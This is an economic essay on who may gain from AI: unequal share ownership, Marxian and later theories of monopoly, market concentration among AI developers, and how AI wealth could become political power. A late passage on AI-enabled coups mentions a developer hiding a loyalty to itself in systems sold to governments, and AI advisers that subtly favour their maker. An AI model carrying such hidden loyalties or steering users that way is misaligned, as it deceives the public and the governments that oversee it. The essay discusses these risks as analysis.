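Shareholders with little say still receive the profits, and the number of shareholders matters more if AI replaces workers. Trammell and Patel begin their argument with the unequal ownership of shares in the US, measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). They put it well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, compared with 0.75 for all wealth and 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits. It would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all shares in equal parts. In 2022, 42% of Americans had no shares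 at all.

Unequal ownership of capital has mattered less than it might have because most income comes from work. The inequality also partly corrects itself. When the rich invest more, each extra machine adds less to output, so returns fall, while workers with more equipment become more valuable and their wages rise. Trammell and Patel think this correction ends once machines can do without workers, and income then goes to whoever owns the machines.

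If everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, the income Gini would rise to match the wealth Gini, about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in their homes, and ordinary houses don't help build or run robots. They suggest perhaps 0.95, even before any further divergence. The highest income Gini on record for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

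The gap could then widen every year, since rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10% and reinvests all of it, while another has $1 million, earns 7% and reinvests half. After 20 years the first has about $67 million and the second about $2 million, so the first family has gone from 10 times as much wealth as the second to about 34 times as much.

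Private markets are one reason for the difference in returns. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of technology that outsiders cannot easily value, so that firms get better terms from large investors who can examine it closely. By Timcke's figures, for example, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion in mid-2026. That is a thirteenfold increase before the public could buy its shares, even after subtracting all $141 billion it has raised from investors.

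The argument depends on full automation. While production still needs people, Trammell and Patel expect more capital to raise wages, and labour's share of income could even grow. Once production is fully automated, people without capital could no longer earn any by working, so who owned capital at the time of the change would matter for generations.

### Ways to spread ownership

Index and pension funds already give many people a stake in AI. Roberts cites a Bank of America figure that AI-linked companies make up about 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so someone with $50,000 in a fund that tracks it has about $20,000 in those companies. Trammell and Patel complained that American retirement savers could not invest directly in xAI, Musk's AI company. Savers can now buy shares in SpaceX, which xAI became part of and which went public in June. But the offering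 was about 4% of SpaceX, and small investors were due to get about 30% of that, or little more than 1% of the company.

Household shareholdings are also too small to replace wages. At a return of 5%, a household needs $1 million of shares to replace a $50,000 salary. Pension funds extend share ownership to people who would never buy shares themselves, but pensions usually depend on past earnings, so they would do little for a generation that never had jobs.

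Founders' pledges are much larger. At the 20 November share price, the shares that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away were worth about $120 billion, and those in the company's Public Benefit Fund were worth another $75 billion. The pledges would keep most of the founders' wealth from passing to their heirs, but they would not give the public any say over the company or over which causes get the money.

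Charities can also be slow to spend. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The ratio should rise, because the foundation acquired its stake only in October and shares in a private company are hard to sell. But Trammell and Patel expect patient foundations to own a growing part of the economy, because in an automated world their returns would far exceed the 5% of assets that US law typically requires foundations to spend each year.

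A government could instead buy shares for all its citizens. Alaska's Permanent Fund has done something like this with oil money since the 1970s, and it pays residents a yearly dividend. To pay each of roughly 340 million Americans $10,000 a year from a 5% return, a fund would need $68 trillion, or about 45 times Anthropic's value in November. If full automation raised the return to 50%, as in the model of rich and poor countries, $6.8 trillion would be enough. This gives governments a reason to buy early, before share prices reflect such returns.

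Trammell and Patel prefer a steep tax on capital, with heavier taxes on large inheritances. They acknowledge that investors would move their capital to countries with lower taxes, the same problem that poor countries would face in taxing automated factories. A public fund is less exposed to this problem because it can own shares in companies anywhere, but the government still has to raise the money to buy them. The fund's managers would also gain influence over the companies it invests in. The government could avoid this by holding non-voting shares, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, but then the founders would stay in control while citizens received the dividends.

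## What decides whether the gains go to a few developers

A public fund that owns shares in AI developers can pay citizens a dividend only if the developers make a profit, and none of Marx's six factors guarantees that. The factors raise the profits of firms in general. Whether one firm keeps much more than its share of those profits depends mainly on how many other firms can sell the same thing.

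### The inventor's extra profit

Marx came closest to this question when he discussed the firm that uses an invention before its rivals do. In the shilling example from *Capital Vol. III Part III*, that firm earns nearly 13% until its rivals adopt the new method and the price falls.

Both the firms that use AI and the firms that develop it can be in the inventor's position. An insurer that settles claims with AI before its competitors do earns extra profit until they buy the same AI and premiums fall. The developer gains as the AI spreads, because every insurer that catches up becomes another customer. The developer's extra profit ends only when another developer offers something as good.

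### One supplier or several

Suppose an AI service saves its user $50 on each insurance claim and costs the developer $10 to supply. The price determines how the user and the developer split the $40 gain. If several developers offer equally good services, they can undercut each other to win customers, and the price approaches $10. A developer without competitors can charge almost $50, though most real cases lie in between.

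| Suppliers | Highest price | User keeps | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several equal ones | $10 | $40 | $0 |
| Several equal ones, but switching costs the user $5 a claim | $15 | $35 | $5 |
| One leader, and rivals whose service saves $40 | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| One leader, and rivals whose service saves $20 | $40 | $10 | $30 |
| Only one | $50 | $0 | $40 |

In the third row, a user who chooses a rival pays $10 and saves $40, for a gain of $30. The leader has to offer the user at least the same gain, so it can charge at most $20. Its profit is only the $10 by which its service is better. Having the best model is therefore far less profitable than having a monopoly if the next-best model is nearly as good.

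Even a monopolist rarely gets all the gains, because some users save more than others. Suppose half of them save $50 a claim and the other half save $35. At a price of $50, the developer earns $40 a claim from one user in every two. At $35, it earns $25 from each of the two, or $50 in all, so it chooses the lower price and the first group keeps $15 a claim.

Moggi (2026) warns against reading high revenue per employee at AI companies as high productivity in *The AI Regime*, a working paper from the Sant'Anna School. In the table, a sole supplier's staff bring in five times as much money per claim as competing suppliers' staff do for the same work.

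### Concentration and centralisation

Chapter 25 of *Capital Volume One*, *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, separates two ways a company can come to own more capital. Marx calls it concentration when a company reinvests its own profits. This is slow, because it depends on the growth of wealth in society as a whole. New companies also keep forming, and families divide their fortunes among heirs. In centralisation, existing capital changes hands when one company buys or ruins another, or when many owners pool their money in a joint-stock company.

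Suppose ten firms each have a capital of 10, earn 10% a year and reinvest all of it. After ten years each has about 26, still a tenth of the total. If one of them had bought four others at the start, it would have owned half the industry at once, without any new capital. Marx thought centralisation reaches its limit only when a single company owns everything.

Marx names competition and credit as the two strongest causes of centralisation. Larger firms can usually produce more cheaply, and the minimum sum needed to enter an industry rises as equipment gets more expensive. Large capitals can also grow by more each year than small ones, even at a lower rate of profit, since 1,000 at 10% earns 100 and 100 at 20% earns 20. Credit gathers savings from all over society into a few hands. He remarks that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for individual capitalists to save enough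 to build one.

AI developers have grown largely through this pooling of other people's money. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors, while its adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion. Few leading developers have been taken over, though SpaceX has absorbed xAI, and Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in 2024 without buying the company.

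Capital also splits, and Marx says in chapter 15 of Volume III that centralisation would soon bring down capitalism if other forces did not continually disperse capital. Anthropic is an example of this dispersal, because former OpenAI employees founded it. Credit made this possible, since investors who lend to an established company will also finance its former staff if they expect a better return.

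### Monopoly in later Marxist theory

Marx's theory of the average rate of profit assumes that capital can move to wherever profits are highest. In *Finance Capital* (1910), the Austrian Marxist Rudolf Hilferding considers what happens when it cannot. He uses the example of iron-ore mines that form a cartel and raise their prices. Pig-iron producers pay more for ore but cannot charge more for iron, so their profits fall. They cannot easily open their own mines to compete, so the cartel's high profits persist.

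He then works through an example of a whole economy. Cartelised industries have a capital of 50 billion and earn 20% on it, so their products sell for 60 billion. Other industries buy 50 billion of these products and consumers buy the rest. He then considers what happens if the cartels raise prices by a tenth.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other industries pay the cartels | 50 | 55 |
| Consumers pay the cartels | 10 | 11 |
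| Cartels' profit | 10 | 16 |
| Other industries' profit | 10 | 5 |

Of the 6 billion that the cartels gain, 5 billion comes from other capitalists and only 1 billion from consumers. Hilferding sees these gains as limited, because the other industries must earn enough to keep producing and consumers must not cut back too much. An AI developer faces the same limits, because a customer that gains nothing from the service will not buy it.

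Hilferding also explains why an inventor's extra profit might never disappear. When a new competitor needs an enormous amount of capital, only the banks can supply it, and they do not want to harm a cartel in which they have an interest. Technical progress then lowers the cartel's costs without lowering its prices.

AI fits half of this description, because newcomers need enormous sums but investors have so far financed several rivals at once. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. The money helps keep a competitor in business, but the shares also give Google a reason not to want Anthropic's profits to fall too far.

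The American economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy went further in *Monopoly Capital* (1966). Monthly Review's *Monopoly Capital at the Half-Century Mark* explains their argument that a few giant firms dominate the modern economy, set their own prices and avoid price wars, so they keep the savings when they cut costs. Baran and Sweezy therefore replaced Marx's falling rate of profit with a tendency of the surplus to rise, where the surplus is roughly the difference between what output costs and what it sells for. In their account, firms then struggle to find profitable uses for the money, and the economy tends to stagnate.

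Other Marxists objected that this abandons Marx's theory of value. Mattick (1966) regards monopoly as typical of capitalism's infancy and old age, and thinks a monopoly that eliminated competition would mean capitalism was ending. Sweezy answered that whether the rate of profit rises or falls is a historical question, and that Marx's analysis is compatible with either.

A given level of AI ability now costs customers much less than it did a year ago. This looks more like the competition Marx described than like *Monopoly Capital*, in which giant firms avoid undercutting each other. But developers could still avoid price wars over their newest models, which have fewer rivals.

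### How many developers the market has room for

Training a model is a fixed cost, because the developer pays it once however many claims the model then settles. High fixed costs can create a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, give the definition as

cost(Q) < cost(Q₁) + cost(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂

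Here one firm makes the quantity Q, or two firms make Q₁ and Q₂. For example, one factory might be able to make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If somebody builds a second factory, competition drives the price of a ball down to the cost of making one more, and neither owner recovers the cost of building their factory.

In the insurance example, suppose that training a model costs $600 million and that insurers have 30 million claims for it to settle.

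| Developers | Claims each | Training cost per claim | Total cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | $20 | $30 |
| 2 | 15 million | $40 | $50 |
| 3 | 10 million | $60 | $70 |

Since insurers will not pay more than $50, the market can support at most two developers, and two only if they do not undercut each other. With 300 million claims, it could support 20. The number of developers therefore depends on whether demand grows faster than the cost of training.

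Recently, the revenue of frontier developers has grown faster than the cost of training. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. If compute gets a third cheaper each year, the cost of training grows about 2.9-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, but its 45% rise still amounts to 4.4-fold a year.

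This comparison probably makes the market look a little better than it is, because developers also spend heavily on research and failed experiments. Anthropic's total spending on compute quadruples every year, about as fast as its revenue grew in that quarter. If revenue growth slowed further and spending growth did not, some developers would have to merge or leave the market.

### Whether scale favours the leader

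Moggi starts from the same fact as Goldstein and Salib, that models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more compute, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Moggi argues that this makes concentration a lasting feature of AI, because better models attract more users, data and money, which developers use to build still better models. The gains are largest when compute, data and model design grow together, so a rival that has only one of the three cannot catch up. Moggi also notes that rule-based AI research from the 1950s to the 1980s needed little compute and took place in many universities, and that the industry became more concentrated as the demand for compute rose.

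Goldstein and Salib argue that followers have an advantage because each further step in ability takes many times more compute than the last. A slightly worse model therefore takes much less compute to train. Under Ho and colleagues' formula linking ability to training compute, a developer with equally good algorithms is two and a half months behind the leader with half its compute, about eight months behind with a tenth, and 17 months behind with a hundredth.

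By these numbers, a developer that spends ten times as much as a rival gains an eight-month lead. Whether that is a good investment depends on how much customers will pay for a better model, as in the third and fourth rows of the price table. A drug company may pay almost any price for the model that finds the right molecule, while an insurer with routine claims will pay little for abilities it does not use.

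The estimate leaves out the leader's algorithms, which may be secret or work better at larger scale. Goldstein and Salib expect algorithms to spread and fast-following to continue indefinitely. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o within months. They also cite a report that DeepSeek trained a later model for $294,000. That figure covers only the last stage of training, on top of a base model that cost about $6 million, and neither figure includes the earlier research. Following therefore costs more than these figures, though still much less than leading.

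### Data, cloud companies and switching

Social media companies became hard to challenge because each new user made the service more valuable to the others. AI could work similarly if conversations with users improved the next model. Goldstein and Salib think these conversations mattered more before late 2024, when developers improved models mainly by training them on more human-written text. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment that checks its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Progress therefore depends on how many good environments a developer's engineers can build.

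They are probably right about problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. It's harder to build an environment that can distinguish good answers from bad ones for work such as writing a persuasive letter or planning a merger. A record of what customers accepted, corrected or threw away could be valuable there, and the developer with the most customers has the largest record. Even in programming, Interconnects expects closed developers to benefit from the feedback their coding tools collect.

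Moggi gives more weight to ownership of chips and data centres. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains its own models, while Anthropic has to buy most of its compute from competitors. Hilferding's pig-iron producers faced the same problem and solved it by buying mines. Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips and may be moving in that direction.

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They acknowledge that this excludes arguments about companies that own several layers of the industry, but consider the effect of such ownership hard to predict. Google's chips, for example, brought new competition to Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib could therefore be right that AI models are not a natural monopoly even if a few companies that sell compute end up with most of the money.

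Customers can usually switch AI models by sending their requests to a different company. Switching is harder once a firm has tested its procedures with one model, trained its staff to use it and connected it to its files. An AI agent that has been used in an office for two years may have stored a lot of information about how the office runs, which the firm may not be able to move to another company's model. Switching is easier than replacing, say, a bank's accounting system, but it could become harder as agents take over longer tasks.

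Even large network effects do not always last. Goldstein and Salib note that MySpace collapsed quickly after Facebook entered the market, and that TikTok and YouTube exist alongside Facebook.

### Whether some monopoly is useful

Temporary market power gives companies a reason to invent. If competitors could match every new model on the day of its release, the price in the insurance example would fall to $10 and nobody would recover the $600 million spent on training. Goldstein and Salib rely on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even if AI developers gained some market power, governments should do nothing about it for now, because price controls could discourage research and lead to higher prices later.

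The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman disagree. They propose that governments consider regulating prices, financing competitors or offering a public alternative before the industry consolidates. Waiting also makes regulation harder, because a company with a secure monopoly has more money to oppose it.

Marx agreed that extra profit drives firms to adopt new methods. But he feared that if only a few large, established companies formed new capital, they could live on the sheer mass of their profits, and the "vital flame of production" would go out. The two views are compatible if the lead is short. A developer has a strong reason to work on its next model if it expects to stay ahead for six months, but not if it expects to stay ahead for twenty years.

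### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps build better AI could make such a lead last longer. In Marx's account, an invention brings its first user extra profit but doesn't help the user make the next invention. A better AI model might bring its developer extra profit and also help build the next model.

The most direct evidence is METR's assessment that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, the models would be improving at about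 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

The estimate is uncertain because the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence is secret. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. METR nevertheless found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without needing people, may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

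Faster research does not automatically favour the leader. Suppose a follower is four months behind at the old pace. If both companies double their speed, the follower can reach the leader's present level in two months, so the lead gets shorter. If the leader works at twice the old pace and the follower at only 1.5 times, then after a year the gap has grown from four months of progress at the old pace to ten. The follower then needs almost seven months to reach the leader's current level, up from less than three at the start of the year.

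The lead would therefore grow only if the speed-up differed between companies. According to Lorica, the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, a hint that Anthropic has accelerated more than the industry as a whole. It could also mean that Anthropic was catching up with others during part of this period.

Much depends on who can use the best models. Followers can use the leader's public models in their own research, but not the stronger ones it keeps private. A leader with the best model to assist its research and the most compute for experiments could pull ahead even if every invention eventually leaked. Leading models currently differ little in public comparisons, which does not suggest that this has happened.

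### Who has gained from innovation in the past

History suggests that innovators keep very little of the gains from their work. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. He estimated that they kept about 7% at first, and that their extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year. At that rate, a 7% share falls to 2.3% after five years and to less than 1% after ten.

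A small share of a very large gain can still make a company rich. If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, Nordhaus's average share of 2.2% would be $220 billion. Anthropic would need a profit of about $75 billion a year to earn 5% on its November market value. At the same 2.2% share, its models alone would have to create gains of $3.4 trillion a year. Investors who pay that price must expect either enormous gains or a much larger share for the developer than inventors have usually received.

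Nordhaus's 2.2% is also an average across every kind of innovation in the business economy outside farming, from better stock control to new drugs. Most of these innovations were easy to copy. A company with a patent or a network of users, such as a drug maker or a social media company, may keep far more than the average.

Early estimates for AI resemble the historical pattern. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American consumers gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while the main developers took in about $7 billion, so users would have kept about 93% of the combined sum. They asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. But people's answers to such questions are imprecise, and many users had free services that investors paid for.

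Developers' revenue has risen so much since then that the 2024 ratio is a poor guide to today's. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute. If compute were the only cost in the insurance example, a developer with that ratio would charge about $21 and keep $11, close to the row with one leader and strong rivals. Anthropic's margin on running models is higher than this ratio implies, because its compute bill includes training. How much its customers save is unknown.

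### Market shares

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about ten times as much AI revenue as China's six leading AI firms combined, or about 91% of the eight companies' total. Revenue is far more concentrated than ability, since the best open-weight models are only months behind. This supports Moggi's view that a small lead in ability can go with a large lead in revenue.

Revenue overstates the concentration, however, because it leaves out the use of open-weight models that companies run on their own computers. The option to run these models also limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

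The leading position has not been secure either. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in about 16 months if it started with a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. Goldstein and Salib count three developers at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), or perhaps three and a half if xAI is included. A market with so few companies is concentrated by any ordinary standard, but its customers have been willing to switch.

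### Developers, chip makers and cloud companies

A developer can face so much competition that it earns nothing while its suppliers get rich. In the insurance example, suppose chips account for $6 of the $10 it costs to settle a claim, and only one company makes them. The chipmaker could raise its price to $46 before the service cost $50 and insurers stopped buying. The chipmaker would get the whole gain even if a hundred developers were competing.

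So far, the suppliers have done best. Roberts cites an estimate by Brian Green that Nvidia and the largest cloud companies accounted for around 80% of the recent increase in US non-financial corporate profits. This is a single estimate, and Roberts doesn't give the underlying figures, but it is consistent with where firms have invested. According to Roberts, investment in IT equipment grew by 11% a year over the past three years and investment in software by 8%, while all other US investment fell by 1.6% a year.

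According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 on compute and 33 cents on staff and other costs, which left an adjusted operating profit of 19 cents. Chip makers receive part of the 48 cents, and they also profit from data centres that are still being built and have no customers yet.

Chip makers depend on developers, though. Cloud companies buy chips because they expect to rent them to developers, who can pay only while customers or investors provide the money. If models became so cheap that developers made no profit, demand for chips could still grow because more people would use AI. But if customers wanted less AI than investors expect, the suppliers' profits would fall too.

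Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which AI companies have vast revenue but very thin margins, so their profits are large by today's standards but modest relative to the economy. A developer with revenue of $5 trillion and a margin of 2% would earn $100 billion. In their scenario, AI reduces wealth inequality, although the companies remain immensely powerful.

### Whether users keep the gain

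When competition among developers is strong, users keep most of the gain, but those users may be a few large companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI will make firms larger and industries more concentrated. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local. For example, a café manager knows things about the neighbourhood's tastes that head office does not.

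Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a chain in which head office owns the cafés with one in which the managers do. A manager who owns the café works harder at learning local tastes, because that knowledge pays even if the manager falls out with the chain. Head office can coordinate all the cafés, which makes each manager's effort worth more. Write λ for how many times more valuable the effort becomes under joint direction, and α for the fraction of its value that the manager could obtain alone. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

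λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get 20% of the value alone, joint direction would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

That condition applies only if head office can obtain the managers' knowledge. As long as the knowledge stays in their heads, the model favours local ownership. AI turns that knowledge into data that a company can store, copy and analyse. Walmart, for example, can learn about a town's shopping habits from its sales records. AI also lets head office process far more information than human managers could.

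Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with their prediction, but much of the research on rising concentration concerns older information technology. They also describe conditions that could still favour small firms. A small shop can rent the same model as Walmart, but not Walmart's data. If small shops lose, a few large retailers could keep much of the money AI saves, even when developers charge barely more than their costs. Where those retailers compete with each other, they would pass the savings on to shoppers through lower prices.

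## How economic gains become political power

Marx's six factors concern only profit, and profit doesn't always bring political power. A pension fund, for example, can earn billions without being able to change a law. The factors therefore leave open how AI wealth could turn into lasting control over other people. Writers on AI describe several ways. Rulers and employers might stop needing ordinary people, or a small group with enough AI might stop needing anyone's help. A more familiar way is for rich companies to spend money on lobbying and elections.

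### When rulers and employers need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets serve people partly because they cannot work without them. Citizens vote and choose what to buy, but a state also needs them to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff its offices and obey most laws without force. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

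Workers can keep the leverage that strikes give them for a long time while their numbers fall, then lose it quickly when AI takes over the last step that needs a person. Suppose a company earns $1 million a day and a strike stops all of its work. If AI later does nine-tenths of the work, and people's tasks are separate from it, a strike costs the company only $100,000 a day. But if every order still has to pass through a person, a strike costs the full $1 million, and a tenth as many workers can impose that loss by striking.

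Taxes change more steadily. The table assumes a tax of 30% on wages and 20% on profits.

| | Wages | Profits | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| After AI, same income | 10 | 90 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| After AI, income doubles | 20 | 180 | 6 | 36 | 42 |

Wages supply 69% of the revenue in the first row and 14% in the others. The government in the last row is richer than before, but it depends on the owners of AI and has little financial reason to care whether most citizens are healthy or educated. Raising the tax on wages would not help much. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from labour as a share of GDP:

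(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income and under 10% when capital receives 90%.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such a government to one that lives on oil. It argues that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring them money or can remove them from power. Rulers with oil depend less on their people for money, and countries rich in natural resources often have poor citizens and bad government, which economists call the resource curse. The intelligence curse would be the same loss of incentive to invest in people, with AI in place of oil. It could be worse, because oil runs out and still takes some people to extract. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue.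 Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Oil states have a more mixed record than the comparison suggests. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Oman is a bad example. Drago and Laine quote a study by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

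Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's generosity by the threat of revolt. Norway did well because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. So the outcome depends on whether people can still remove or frighten rulers who no longer need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that people could do either if the state had AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

Of Marx's factors, the surplus of workers contributes most directly to this route. Cheaper compute speeds it up, and low wages shrink the tax base. So far the surplus is small, with missing jobs for young Americans equal to roughly 1% of employment in the payroll data. The route also has two requirements that no factor on the list meets. AI would have to replace soldiers, police and officials as well as office staff, and rulers would have to find a way around elections, because unemployed citizens' votes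 still count equally.

### A small group with a large AI workforce

Big projects need many people, and their leaders have to keep those people willing to work. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Workers can resign, talk to a journalist or refuse an order. OpenAI's staff helped to reverse their board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 because the company could not run without them. If AI systems had done the company's research, the board could have ignored the staff.

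Control through shares, Marx's sixth factor, helps turn economic gains into political power. Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1% of the general vote even if they give away most of their stock. Voting control determines who may give orders, and an AI workforce would remove the need for other people to carry them out. Cheaper constant capital increases the size of the AI workforce that the same money can buy. If the compute for one AI worker costs $10,000 a year, $1 billion pays for 100,000 of them for a year, and at half the cost it pays for 200,000.

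A group with a large AI workforce would have little power over others if they could use the same models. It would also need models that nobody else has, which depends on how far the leading developer is ahead of its competitors. Hadshar thinks AI that improves AI could let one developer get very far ahead.

The most direct danger is an armed seizure of power, which Hadshar also examined with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. People who stage coups today need soldiers to join them or at least stand aside, and mature democracies almost never have coups. With automated forces, soldiers' consent would matter less. A head of state might have military AI built to obey him instead of the law, a developer might hide a loyalty to itself in systems it sells to the government, or an attacker might break into the systems. These scenarios all depend on governments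 handing over weapons to AI without adequate checks. Hadshar expects armies to be careful, but fears that a rivalry between great powers would hurry them.

A company could also try to outgrow everyone else. No company now earns as much as 1% of world output. If one reached 1% and then grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce half of world output after about 12 years and 99% after about 24. But it would have to buy land, energy and materials from the rest of the world, which would grow richer by selling them, and governments would have more than a decade to intervene. Hadshar calls the calculation naive and the economic routes speculative. A company seems unlikely to keep a monopoly for that long without first controlling a government.

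### Money in politics

Companies can gain political influence through money without mass unemployment or an exceptional lead. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies use their profits to shape laws and public opinion in ways that raise their profits further. The tobacco industry did this for decades. Any factor that raises a developer's profit could strengthen this loop, though the developer's market position will probably matter more than any of Marx's six factors.

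The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether AI companies could turn money into political power. The Next Web (2026) reports that these companies and their backers wanted a single national framework to override state AI laws and sought to defeat lawmakers who pushed for tougher rules. They worked through super PACs, campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that it had raised over $100 million by June. A developer the size of Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 13 hours, so AI companies could have spent far more.

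AI industry money has gone to both sides of the fight over regulation. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs. By late June, groups favouring lighter rules had spent about $22 million and groups favouring safety rules nearly $28 million, according to figures from the newsletter Transformer that Fortune (2026) cites.

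Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed the spending for The Intercept. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate. Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature, lost his primary for Congress in June, though both sides had spent on the race and one result proves little. He said afterwards that the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Those rules matter because voters cannot easily judge an advertisement without knowing who paid for it.

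Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed in November lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the combined spending of the cryptocurrency and AI industries at $250 million. The candidates they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, with $74.7 million spent on losers and $28.3 million on winners. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, adds that the same groups won every race that was never in doubt. Veronica Irwin, in *What the first AI elections tell us*, had already noticed in the early primaries that Leading the Future tended to take credit for sure winners, which makes its success rate a bad measure of influence.

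Most of the $103 million in White's competitive races was probably cryptocurrency money rather than AI money, unless AI groups spent heavily in the final week of the campaign. The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The Democrats also won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements.

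Money tends to buy more political influence where fewer people are watching, for example in the wording of a procurement rule. Even there the industry has had setbacks, such as when the Senate removed a provision that would have overridden state AI laws. But a defeat at the polls in 2026 is weak evidence about a future in which developers are much richer and many people ask AI systems how to vote. Hadshar worries about AI advisers that slightly favour the company that built them, on purpose or because nobody checked. A developer could influence far more people this way than with a television advertisement, and those people would be less likely to notice.

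### How likely experts think it is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered anonymously over three rounds, read each other's reasons and could change their answers. Each expert rated the severity of risks in their own field from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030.

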